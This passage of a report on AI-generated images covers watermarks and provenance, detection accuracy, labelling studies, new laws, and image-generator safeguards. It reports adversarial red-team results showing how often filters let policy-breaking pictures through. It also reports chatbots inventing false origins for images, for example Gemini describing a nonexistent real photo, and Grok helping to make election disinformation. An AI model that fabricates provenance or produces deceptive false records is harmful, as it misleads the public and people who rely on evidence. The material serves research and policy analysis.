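| False alarms | Practically none by chance | Few, depending on the threshold | Anyone can add a false label |
| Who can check | Anyone with compatible software | Anyone with access to the matching detector | Anyone who notices and understands it |

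Provenance data and watermarks can also work together. C2PA allows a watermark to point to an online copy of an image's signed history, so people can still find that history after the original data is lost.

Detectors for invisible watermarks have only recently become available to the public. Google added one to its Gemini chatbot at the end of 2025 and opened a separate website, SynthID.com, on 7 October 2026. Novak (2026) explains in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account. Attackers can learn from a public detector's answers, and Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one defence.

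A watermark also reveals very little about what a tool did to a picture. OpenAI's checker reports that the company's tools generated or exported a file. If an abuse victim uploads a genuine photograph of a bruise to ChatGPT to remove the background, the result may carry the same watermark as a picture of an invented bruise. The abuser's lawyer could then call the injury fake. If the signed C2PA history survives, it could help show what happened, but the victim would do better to keep the original file.

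People may try to fill this gap by asking a chatbot what changed. Novak generated a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, and uploaded it to Gemini. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-generated or edited, but then described it as a real photograph, taken in Florida in March 2024, to which someone had added Grimace. Novak could find no such photograph. A user who trusted this explanation because the detection was correct would have wrongly believed that a real photograph of the golf outing existed.

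### Cameras, newsrooms and OpenAI

Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025. In 2024 the BBC's verification team began attaching Content Credentials to some of its material, with an account of how the team had checked the pictures. This is a good use of the standard, because a signature can show which newsroom vouches for a caption, even though it can't prove that the caption is true.

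OpenAI began adding signed data to generated images in 2024, at first without a watermark. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, announced an invisible watermark as well, but only the company's internal tools could check it. In May OpenAI replaced that watermark with SynthID and opened a public checker. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which followed in September, uses both C2PA and SynthID, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The marks cover supported images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

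Using both methods is better than using either alone. If a newspaper receives the original file, the signed data can give it a detailed history of the image. If it receives a screenshot, it may still find the watermark. Olivia Reingold's picture of a woman's shoes and handbag shows the benefit, since detection tools found OpenAI's watermark data after she posted it on X.

Visible labels have become less common on pictures from these products. OpenAI adds one only if the user asks for it, and researchers found in October 2026 that Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, though it had in the spring. Most viewers will therefore not learn that a picture is generated unless they or the platform check it.

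### What platforms do with the marks

Platforms have often failed to pass this information on. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for an audit published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent.

This figure measures what users saw, not how much of the data survived. A platform might keep the signed data in the file without displaying a label, or delete the data and recognise the picture by other means. Investigators can recover data that a platform has hidden, but not data it has deleted. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST has found that watermarks and metadata are often lost as content moves between platforms.

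Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 and found that every platform except Instagram had increased the share it labelled correctly. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. This suggests that much of the failure is a matter of choice, because other platforms could do the same, at least for developers that apply marks consistently.

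### What California and the European Union require

Laws now require marks that companies used to add voluntarily. California's plan is to label generated content as fake, label a significant portion of real content as real, and display the labels prominently online, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The state passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A second law, signed in October 2025, postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones (Mayer Brown, *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*, 2025). The platforms' duties begin in 2027 and the camera makers' in 2028.

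California rewrote the Act less than two months after it became operative. The amending law, SB 1000, took effect immediately on 30 September (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The Act originally covered only companies whose systems had more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, with exceptions for some video games and, until 2029, assistive technology.

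These providers must put a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio as far as is technically feasible. The mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, either directly or through a link. It must also be extremely difficult to remove. Providers must offer a free tool that lets people check for the mark, though they may use another company's tool. They no longer have to offer users a visible label.

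The law exempts minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing or changing colours. Photographers draw a similar line between adjusting tone and altering content, but the law, unlike the Associated Press, does not limit how far an adjustment may go. An AI tool that darkened a suspect's face, as *Time* did with O. J. Simpson's, might not have to mark the result.

SB 1000 also bars providers from demanding more personal information than the law strictly requires before letting someone use a checking tool. Whether a compulsory login meets that standard is debatable.

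Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. People and organisations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition covers most false records but might miss a convincing picture of a flood in a town that does not exist.

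These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Indicator reports that all providers offering products in the EU had until 2 December to make their content detectable. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice adds detail, and the 82 signatories of its section on marking agreed to build detectors. OpenAI, which has made commitments under the code, extended its marks to text in the EU in October.

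Compliance was poor at first. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney and TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The tests took place within days of the deadline, so later results may be better, but most of these companies had known about the California law for nearly two years.

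### Chatbots that fail to recognise generated images

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of using a detector. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) reports that people in the Philippines did this with a viral picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot failed to identify the picture as a fabrication, although it had generated the picture itself.

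The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested this more systematically from February to August 2026. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election images, then asked popular chatbots whether the images were authentic. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at this. The chatbots often accepted generated images as real, including ones they had generated. They sometimes linked an image to a supposed event or credited it to a real photographer.

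The researchers tested the chatbots again after California's law became operative on 2 August. Norden said that only Gemini read the hidden data and improved as a result. It also told users what it had found and advised them to look for other sources. The other chatbots continued to fail. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the law requires digital labels in the images, but most chatbots don't look for them.

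A chatbot can't recognise its own pictures because it normally has no access to those it made for other people, and the network that answers questions about an image is not a watermark detector. It may notice a sixth finger or garbled text, but such flaws will become rarer as generators improve. Developers could largely fix this for their own pictures by having the chatbot run the company's detector whenever someone asks if an image is real. California already requires checking tools to work without a visit to the provider's website, so the technical obstacle should be small. When the detector finds nothing, the chatbot should say that it can't tell whether the image is real.

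### Why a missing mark proves nothing

When a reliable detector finds a generator's mark, the picture very probably passed through that generator, but the absence of a mark is much harder to interpret. When Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, SynthID.com reported that none of its partners was likely to have made it. This was correct, and the site warned that another company's system might have made it, but a hurried reader could still have taken the result as evidence that the picture was genuine.

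A check may find no mark on an image even when a participating company's tool generated it. OpenAI lists several innocent explanations. For example, the image may predate the marks or come from an unsupported product, or heavy compression may have damaged the watermark.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 flood pictures, 50 genuine and 50 generated, and a detector finds marks in 30 of the generated ones. Of the 70 that remain, 20 are generated, so an unmarked picture has a 29 per cent chance of being generated, down from 50 per cent before the check. This calculation assumes that people who want to deceive the newsroom use the same generators as everyone else. If all 50 generated pictures come from people who chose a generator that adds no mark, the detector finds nothing and the chance stays at 50 per cent. The check is therefore least informative about pictures meant to deceive, which are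 the ones the newsroom most needs to catch.

A missing camera signature is also weak evidence that a picture is fake. Most cameras and phones do not sign their pictures, and platforms may delete the signatures of those that do. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it does not want unsigned pictures to become a lower class of evidence. If courts or insurers treated them that way, people with old phones would suffer most. The café owner's unsigned picture may well be genuine, but the insurer would still have to check it against the river gauge.

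## How well viewers spot false images, and what labels change

When a picture has no signature or watermark, most people judge by eye whether a camera recorded it. In experiments, they are right about 50 to 85 per cent of the time, depending largely on which pictures the researchers chose.

### What the public can see

*Can You Trust What You See?*, from June 2026, reports the test closest to the café owner's insurance claim. The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators made new pictures from the descriptions. Then 136 adults, who weren't required to have forensic training, each judged 20 pictures, half of them genuine.

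When participants gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but accuracy varied widely by generator. They spotted 93 per cent of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51 per cent of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, which is no better than guessing. A fraudulent claimant could therefore nearly halve the risk of detection by switching from Qwen-Image-Plus to Gemini 3 Pro Image.

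Participants also rejected 35.8 per cent of the genuine photographs. They did worst on receipts, calling 51.3 per cent of the real ones synthetic. One participant complained that the creased and blurred parts "do not join up naturally", but thermal paper does crease and warp. Telling people to look harder for flaws could make this worse, because a genuine photograph taken in a hurry has plenty of them.

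More time did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72 per cent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 per cent, probably because people spent longer on the harder pictures. But participants had some idea of when they were guessing. Their accuracy rose from about 30 per cent when they had little confidence to 82 per cent when they were completely certain.

Viewers did much better with faces in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). In that study, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, some real and some made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and their average score was 85.2 per cent. People on computers did slightly better than people on phones. Accuracy fell with age, from about 88 per cent among people in their twenties to about 66 per cent among people in their sixties. Participants who looked at texture, or for a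 painted look, tended to score higher.

Accuracy in three other experiments ranged from 54 to 76 per cent. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online quiz by Microsoft researchers in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62 per cent of the time. The quiz used older generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes a test in which more than 50,000 people recognised 76 per cent of generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people averaged 54 per cent.

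Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, which explains much of the gap. Anyone planning to deceive people can do the same by making twenty pictures of a flooded bridge and posting the most convincing one. The 85 per cent score is a fair guide to how often people recognise an ordinary generated portrait from 2025, but the scores near 50 per cent are a better guide for a picture selected to fool them. Participants in these experiments also knew that some pictures were fake, while people scrolling through the news have no such warning.

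### What experts can see

Scientific images let researchers separate the effect of training from that of everyday experience, because most people have never seen kidney tissue under a microscope. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed eight genuine and eight generated images of mouse kidney tissue to 816 students at German universities. The 290 who had never seen such images were right 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for the 526 with biomedical training. Ten of the trained students made no mistakes.

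The researchers made the false images by adapting Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator. They trained one version on three genuine images and the other on 15, and both groups of students found the second version's images harder to detect. A forger with access to a laboratory's archive could train a version on hundreds. But the "experts" in this study were mostly undergraduates, and an experienced pathologist might do better.

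*Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (October 2026) reported that 11 experts could not reliably tell real images of microtubules, the thin protein tubes inside cells, from generated ones. Each trial put a real image beside a generated one with the same arrangement of tubes, and the expert had to pick the real one. The group was small, and some of its members were not microscopists but machine-learning researchers who inspect generated images as part of their job.

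In a larger survey, Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford and colleagues asked 250 scientists whether microscope images of nanomaterials were real or fake. Participants could also answer "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter, a research cluster at the University of Hamburg. Chemistry World reports that even experts found it essentially impossible to tell the real images from the fakes. The kidney forgeries had required someone to train a model, but Davydiuk needed only ChatGPT and simple text prompts to make pictures of materials that do not exist, including one the team called "nano-cheetos".

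Doctors do somewhat better when they know to look for generated images. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41 per cent mentioned generated images. Once they knew, they classified 75 per cent of the images correctly. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, 53 doctors who perform colonoscopies scored 73 per cent, recognising 80 per cent of the real images and 66 per cent of the generated ones.

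The 41 per cent figure is the more worrying one for journals and courts. A reviewer is usually thinking about a paper's subject rather than whether its images are real, much as the radiologists were thinking about image quality. Seniority doesn't seem to help, since the radiologists' accuracy was unrelated to their years of experience. In *When expertise fails*, junior dermatologists spotted a false picture of a skin disease more often than senior ones, but the study tested 31 doctors on a single generated image, so the difference may be due to chance.

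### Software and the base rate

If experts can't tell, an editor may turn to a detector, a program that estimates whether AI made an image. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on 48 western blots generated with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones published in 2015, before such generators existed. The best detector, a website called Is It AI?, flagged 46 of the fakes but also 22 of the genuine blots.

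The share of fakes that a detector flags is its sensitivity, here 0.958. The share of genuine images that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity, here 0.542. Neither number tells an editor how likely a flagged figure is to be fake, because that also depends on how common fakes are. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of fakes among the figures checked, then

P(fake | flagged) = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

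Suppose a publisher runs the detector on 10,000 blots and one in 100 is fake. The detector flags about 96 of the 100 fakes and about 4,540 of the 9,900 genuine blots. Only about 2 per cent of the roughly 4,636 flagged blots are fake, so an editor who challenged every one would almost always be challenging a genuine image. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only about four of the roughly 5,364 unflagged blots are fake, or fewer than one in 1,000.

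The table shows the same calculation for several detectors. The last two rows cover general-purpose AI models tested on portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Images | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Flags that are right if 1 in 100 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | Blots with four lanes | 95.8% | 45.8% | 2.1% |
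| Is It AI? | The same blots cropped to two lanes | 58.3% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Illuminarty | Blots with four lanes | 70.8% | 58.3% | 1.2% |
| Hive Moderation | Blots with four lanes | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Portraits | 87.1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5 missed none of the fakes, but more than 95 per cent of its flags would be wrong at this base rate. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some fakes but would be far more useful to an editor, because it flagged only one of the 66 real photographs. The 37 per cent figure is very uncertain because it depends on that one error. If the model had flagged two real photographs, the figure would drop to about 22 per cent.

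The second row shows how much these percentages can change with cropping. Gosselin cropped each blot from four lanes to two and ran the detector again. False alarms fell from 22 to 4, but missed fakes rose from 2 to 20, so an author could change the detector's verdict on a figure by cropping it.

If one blot in 100 is fake, a detector as sensitive as Is It AI? would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of genuine blots for half of its flags to be right. Commercial tools for journals aim for something like this. Proofig AI, which several large publishers use, has a setting that keeps false alarms very low, so that editors aren't overwhelmed or led to accuse honest authors. That setting also makes it miss fakes. Chemistry World reports that when Mike Rossner, who advises on image integrity, ran Proofig on Davydiuk and Besford's article, it caught none of the generated pictures. When the company's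 founder ran it, it flagged one of the figures.

This is the right compromise for a first check, provided that editors do not treat a pass as proof that an image is genuine. Suppose a detector caught only half of the fakes but wrongly flagged one genuine blot in 1,000. If 100 of 10,000 blots were fake, it would flag 50 fakes and about ten genuine blots, so about five out of six flags would be right. An editor could then request the original files for those 60 blots. The other 50 fakes would still pass, so editors would have good reason to ask other authors for their files too.

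Detectors also go out of date quickly. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested three specialised detectors, all based on work from 2023 or earlier, on 1,200 generated pictures. One caught none of them, another 1.2 per cent and the third 9.2 per cent. Generated scientific figures are also difficult to detect because they imitate the layout and dense labelling of real ones, according to *SciFigDetect* (2026), a collection of test images for detectors. *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (2024) looks for faint traces that each generator leaves in a blot. These could help investigators connect papers from the same paper mill even when no two figures share a band.

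General-purpose models have quickly become better at recognising generated images, though chatbots often fail to do so in everyday use. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models four labelled examples, then tested them on 198 portraits, one at a time. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched people in their twenties and thirties, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 per cent, against 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties.

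The models are less dependable than these scores suggest. People of all ages were about as likely to mistake a real face for a fake as a fake for a real one, whereas most models leaned strongly one way. Claude Opus 4.8 judged more than two-thirds of the real photographs to be AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted almost everything as real. When the researchers repeated the test but showed the models different examples first, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits.

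### What an "AI-generated" label does

Viewers can learn from a label how an image was made, but they still have to decide what that means for the claim it supports. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing a generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading.

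The effect of a label depended on its wording. In the first experiment, labelling an image as AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. This is a small effect, since a person who had seen the label would be more sceptical than one who had not about 54 per cent of the time, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve. Labelling the image "manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and labelling it "false" reduced belief by 0.23. Those labels also made people less likely to say they would share the post, while the AI label had no clear effect on this.

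In the second experiment, the researchers combined a statement about how the picture was made with a warning that it could mislead people. The label with both an AI statement and the warning reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Such a warning seems sensible when a fact-checker has established that a picture is deceptive, but a platform can't attach it automatically to every watermarked picture, because many generated pictures mislead nobody.

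All the posts in these experiments were false, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell truth from falsehood or just make them doubt whatever has a label. To find out, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with a real photograph or a generated image, with equal numbers of all four combinations. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-generated" label on every generated image. For the last group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts.

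As intended, labels made participants slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with generated images, which they did 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, which had no label.

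To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well each person separated true claims from false ones. If H is the share of true claims that someone believes, F the share of false claims that they believe, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the score is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The group without labels averaged 0.47 and the groups with labels 0.41. A viewer with no leaning towards belief or disbelief would be right about 59 per cent of the time with the first score and about 58 per cent with the second. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels did not produce the improvement that lawmakers hope for.

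The greater belief in unlabelled photographs is a serious side effect, because people have been deceiving others with genuine pictures and false captions for much longer than with generated ones. The footage from the Congo that someone passed off as a rescue in Nepal would correctly have had no AI label, and viewers used to seeing labels on fakes might have trusted it more for that reason. Similarly, when a platform's fact-checks mark some false stories as false, readers find the unmarked false stories more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. That evidence concerns text, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no such effect. The effect on images needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as settled.

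The evidence on real images with a wrong label is weaker still. Participants who saw some wrong labels judged posts with real photographs about as accurately as those who saw only correct labels. But each person saw only a few mislabelled photographs, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label reduced belief in headlines that were true or written by people, but it tested only text. If the label has the same effect on photographs, people might disbelieve an abuse victim's genuine picture because an editing tool added a watermark that triggered an automatic label.

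Missing labels had a clearer effect than wrongly applied ones. When some generated images were left unlabeled, people were more likely to believe the false claims accompanying those images. Platforms that label only some of the generated images they should therefore probably make the rest seem somewhat more credible.

Most participants (75.7 per cent) still wanted labels on real platforms, but they did not trust the labels much. Among people who had seen only correct labels, 67.3 per cent thought they had noticed unlabelled generated images, and 48.9 per cent thought some real photographs had been wrongly labelled as generated. The questions may have prompted these beliefs, but even a perfect labelling system would probably face complaints about errors it had not made.

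When the French press council ruled against the generated picture of Steve Jobs, it assumed that many readers miss captions. In the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment, many participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them, which supports that assumption. Labels probably have less effect in ordinary use than in the experiments, because participants had to answer questions about each post, unlike most people scrolling past one.

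Longer explanations also have drawbacks, at least for text. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles that AI had edited or largely written. Readers' trust fell when a detailed notice explained how the newsroom had used AI, but not when the notice was one line long. Even so, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. Both notices made readers check the article's source more often, which is arguably the purpose of disclosure.

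### Pictures and false memories

These experiments measured belief within minutes of seeing a picture. A picture can do longer-lasting harm if people come to remember the event it shows as real. Kimberley Wade and colleagues tested this in *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002). They obtained childhood photographs of 20 adults from relatives and edited one photograph of each person to show a hot-air balloon ride that the relatives had confirmed never happened. They interviewed each participant three times over one to two weeks about this picture and some genuine ones. By the end, half of the participants remembered at least something about the ride.

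Part of this effect probably came from the interviews, in which a researcher repeatedly encouraged people to remember. In 2005 Maryanne Garry and Wade found that a short written account of the balloon ride, with no picture, produced more false memories than the edited photograph. They suggested that a story leaves people freer to fill in details from their own lives.

Robert Nash and Wade's *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009) tested false video evidence in a setting closer to a police interrogation. Participants played a computer gambling game, and the researchers then falsely accused them of taking money they should have given back. The researchers only told some participants that a video proved it, but showed others a video edited to depict the theft. Those who watched the video were more likely to confess without resistance and to come to believe they had taken the money. A false record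 can therefore corrupt the testimony a court would use to check it. For example, the waiter who authenticates a picture of the café's flooded door may sincerely remember water that he first saw in the picture.

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a series of images, then showed them the images again, either unchanged, edited with AI, or turned into short AI videos. Afterwards they asked what had been in the originals. People who had watched AI videos made from edited images reported about twice as many false memories as people who had seen the unchanged images again. The study tested memory of pictures seen shortly before, which is probably easier to distort than memory of one's own childhood.

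None of these four experiments tested whether a label would have prevented the false memories. The closest evidence comes from a 2018 study by Nash, *Changing Beliefs About Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. In its first experiment, some people saw a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London that Nash had edited to include protesters and unrest. The photograph had a small effect on some of their beliefs about the event, and a comparable effect on people who saw it with a written notice that it was not authentic.

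One explanation is that people remember a picture more easily than the small print beside it, so months later they may recall a crowd of protesters but not the notice. Nash measured beliefs about a public event and found small effects, so his study doesn't prove that labels fail to prevent false memories, but it does make it unsafe to assume that they work. A direct test would repeat Pataranutaporn's experiment with a clear label on the edited pictures and question people again a few weeks later.

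### When someone calls a true report fake

False images can also help people deny real ones. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured this "liar's dividend" in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

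When a scandal was reported in writing, politicians who called the story fake kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. Support rose whether the denial stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or attacked the politician's opponents and the media to rally supporters. The denials mostly failed when participants had seen a video of the scandal.

The difference makes sense, because readers of a written report have to trust a journalist, while viewers of the video could see the politician for themselves. But the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available. A viewer in 2026 has more reason to suspect a video, and "it's a deepfake" is a more plausible excuse for a politician. The researchers didn't test still photographs, which have been easy to fake for longer.

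Other results suggest that many viewers would be receptive to such an excuse. Participants in *Can You Trust What You See?* rejected more than a third of the genuine photographs, even though no one had disputed them. In the label experiment, people in every group were more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more suspicious of both real and fake videos. Public campaigns that simply tell people to distrust what they see could therefore help the politician who was caught on camera.

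These findings apply only loosely to a courtroom. Participants in the politician experiments decided whether to support someone, and party loyalty can affect that decision even when the facts are clear. Jurors decide whether an event took place, and they hear the other side's answer to the denial. A defendant who calls a genuine video fake may therefore gain less than a politician would. However, he needs to raise only a reasonable doubt, and the jurors have all seen convincing fakes.

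## What image generators do when asked for a false record

Labels help viewers only slightly, and many people can't tell a generated picture from a photograph, so it matters a lot which pictures generators will make. Developers publish rules against deceptive images and run filters to enforce them, but in most independent tests since late 2025, a plain request for a false record has usually produced one.

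### The path of a request at OpenAI

Suppose the café owner uploads a photograph of the dry street to ChatGPT and asks for the same street under a metre of brown water. In the September 2026 version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, this request has to pass several checks described in OpenAI's system card, a document about the product's risks and safeguards. A language model first checks the text against the company's policies and refuses the request if it finds a violation. A separate safety model then checks the text and photograph together, and can block the request before the generator draws anything. Once the generator has made the picture, the safety model checks it too, and the user doesn't see the picture if it violates the policies.

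The check on uploads matters because a harmless prompt can become harmful when paired with a particular photograph. "Add a bruise to her cheek" is an ordinary request from a make-up artist planning a film scene, but it is harmful from someone who has uploaded a photograph of his neighbour and wants to accuse her husband of beating her.

Each of these steps compares something with a policy. The card mentions no step that compares the picture with the facts, and no such step could work for the café, since nothing online records how high the water stood at that door. The filters also can't detect how the picture will be used, and the town engineer could make the same request for a planning document.

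OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that break its policies, and used them to test the whole system with two versions of the new model, called Sunburst and Flare, and with the older Images 2.0. According to the card, 0.35 per cent of the political prompts ended with an unsafe picture on the screen for Sunburst, 0.71 per cent for Flare and 1.06 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. The percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, with one unsafe picture shown for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for Images 2.0.

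The table gives Sunburst's results for four of the card's nine categories.

| Prompts written to produce | Picture judged safe | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political images | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The first column is more informative about false records than the last. The system blocked almost nine in ten attempts to get sexual images, but fewer than one in ten attempts to get political ones. Nearly all the political attempts that weren't blocked ended in a picture that OpenAI's test counted as safe. Sometimes the model had presumably drawn something milder than the prompt asked for, and at other times the policy may allow the picture. The table doesn't separate these outcomes, so a false record that the policy permits would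 count as a success.

The card has no category specifically for false records. A footnote places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters. A forged receipt might count as wrongdoing. That is the only category in which Sunburst let through a larger share than Images 2.0, though that difference isn't significant either. A picture of a flood that never happened, with nobody in it, doesn't clearly fit any category.

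OpenAI's *System Card* for Images 2.0 (April 2026) explains how the company grades such a test. The adversarial prompts produced 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each one ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. The check on finished pictures caught 598 of the 685. The check on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the other check missed. Both checks missed the remaining 27, or 0.9 per cent of all the pictures.

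The same card covers a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7 per cent of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22 per cent in the ordinary mode. However, the filters caught a smaller share of its rule-breaking pictures (87.5 per cent, compared with 96.1). As a result, 0.8 per cent of all its pictures broke the rules and got past the filters, about the same share as in the ordinary mode.

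A fixed set of hostile prompts is a good way to compare two versions of a filter, because both are tested on the same requests, but it can't measure how many false records reach the public. OpenAI says that its numbers don't represent everyday use, and the set contains only requests that its writers thought of. The company also grades the pictures against its own policy, so the test can't reveal gaps in that policy.

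### What developers forbid

The developers' policies differ in what they forbid and in whom they make responsible. Google's general policy makes the user responsible. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) quotes a passage from it that forbids people to use Google's tools to support misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices "in order to deceive". A filter would struggle to enforce this rule, because a request for a picture seldom reveals whether the user intends to deceive anyone. Google can also withdraw a product that causes trouble. Its Google Earth tool lasted only a day, according to a report that Wu and colleagues cite.

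According to OpenAI's cards, convincing deepfakes, including "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people, places or events", violate its usage policies. This wording is broader than the categories in the company's tests because it covers places and events. Someone still has to decide whether a picture is sensitive, and while an election memo plainly is, a flooded street probably isn't.

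xAI's list of disallowed activities for its chatbot, Grok, appears to have left out elections. When researchers asked Grok for help with false election pictures, it replied that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix that Grok was probably referring to xAI's published instructions for the chatbot, which mention things such as nuclear weapons and child sexual abuse material. In later runs, Grok no longer gave this explanation but still helped.

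As EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) summarises it, Meta's February 2026 election plan mostly concerns what happens after someone posts a picture. Meta says it labels the AI material it detects and lets users add notes to posts. These measures do little about a picture someone makes with Meta AI and sends to a newspaper.

In March 2024, Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator all had specific policies against election disinformation, but Midjourney often produced it anyway. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran 40 prompts through each of four tools and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of the 160 runs. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 per cent. The tools were especially likely to fail on pictures about voting, such as false evidence involving ballots, while only some of them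 failed on pictures of candidates. That month Midjourney announced that it would block all requests for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Blocking two names is easy to enforce, but it also blocks honest satire and doesn't prevent fake pictures of a stranger stuffing a ballot box.

### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, which found that chatbots are bad at recognising generated pictures, also tested what such tools would say and make. For *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, published in August 2026, its researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six disputed every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing.

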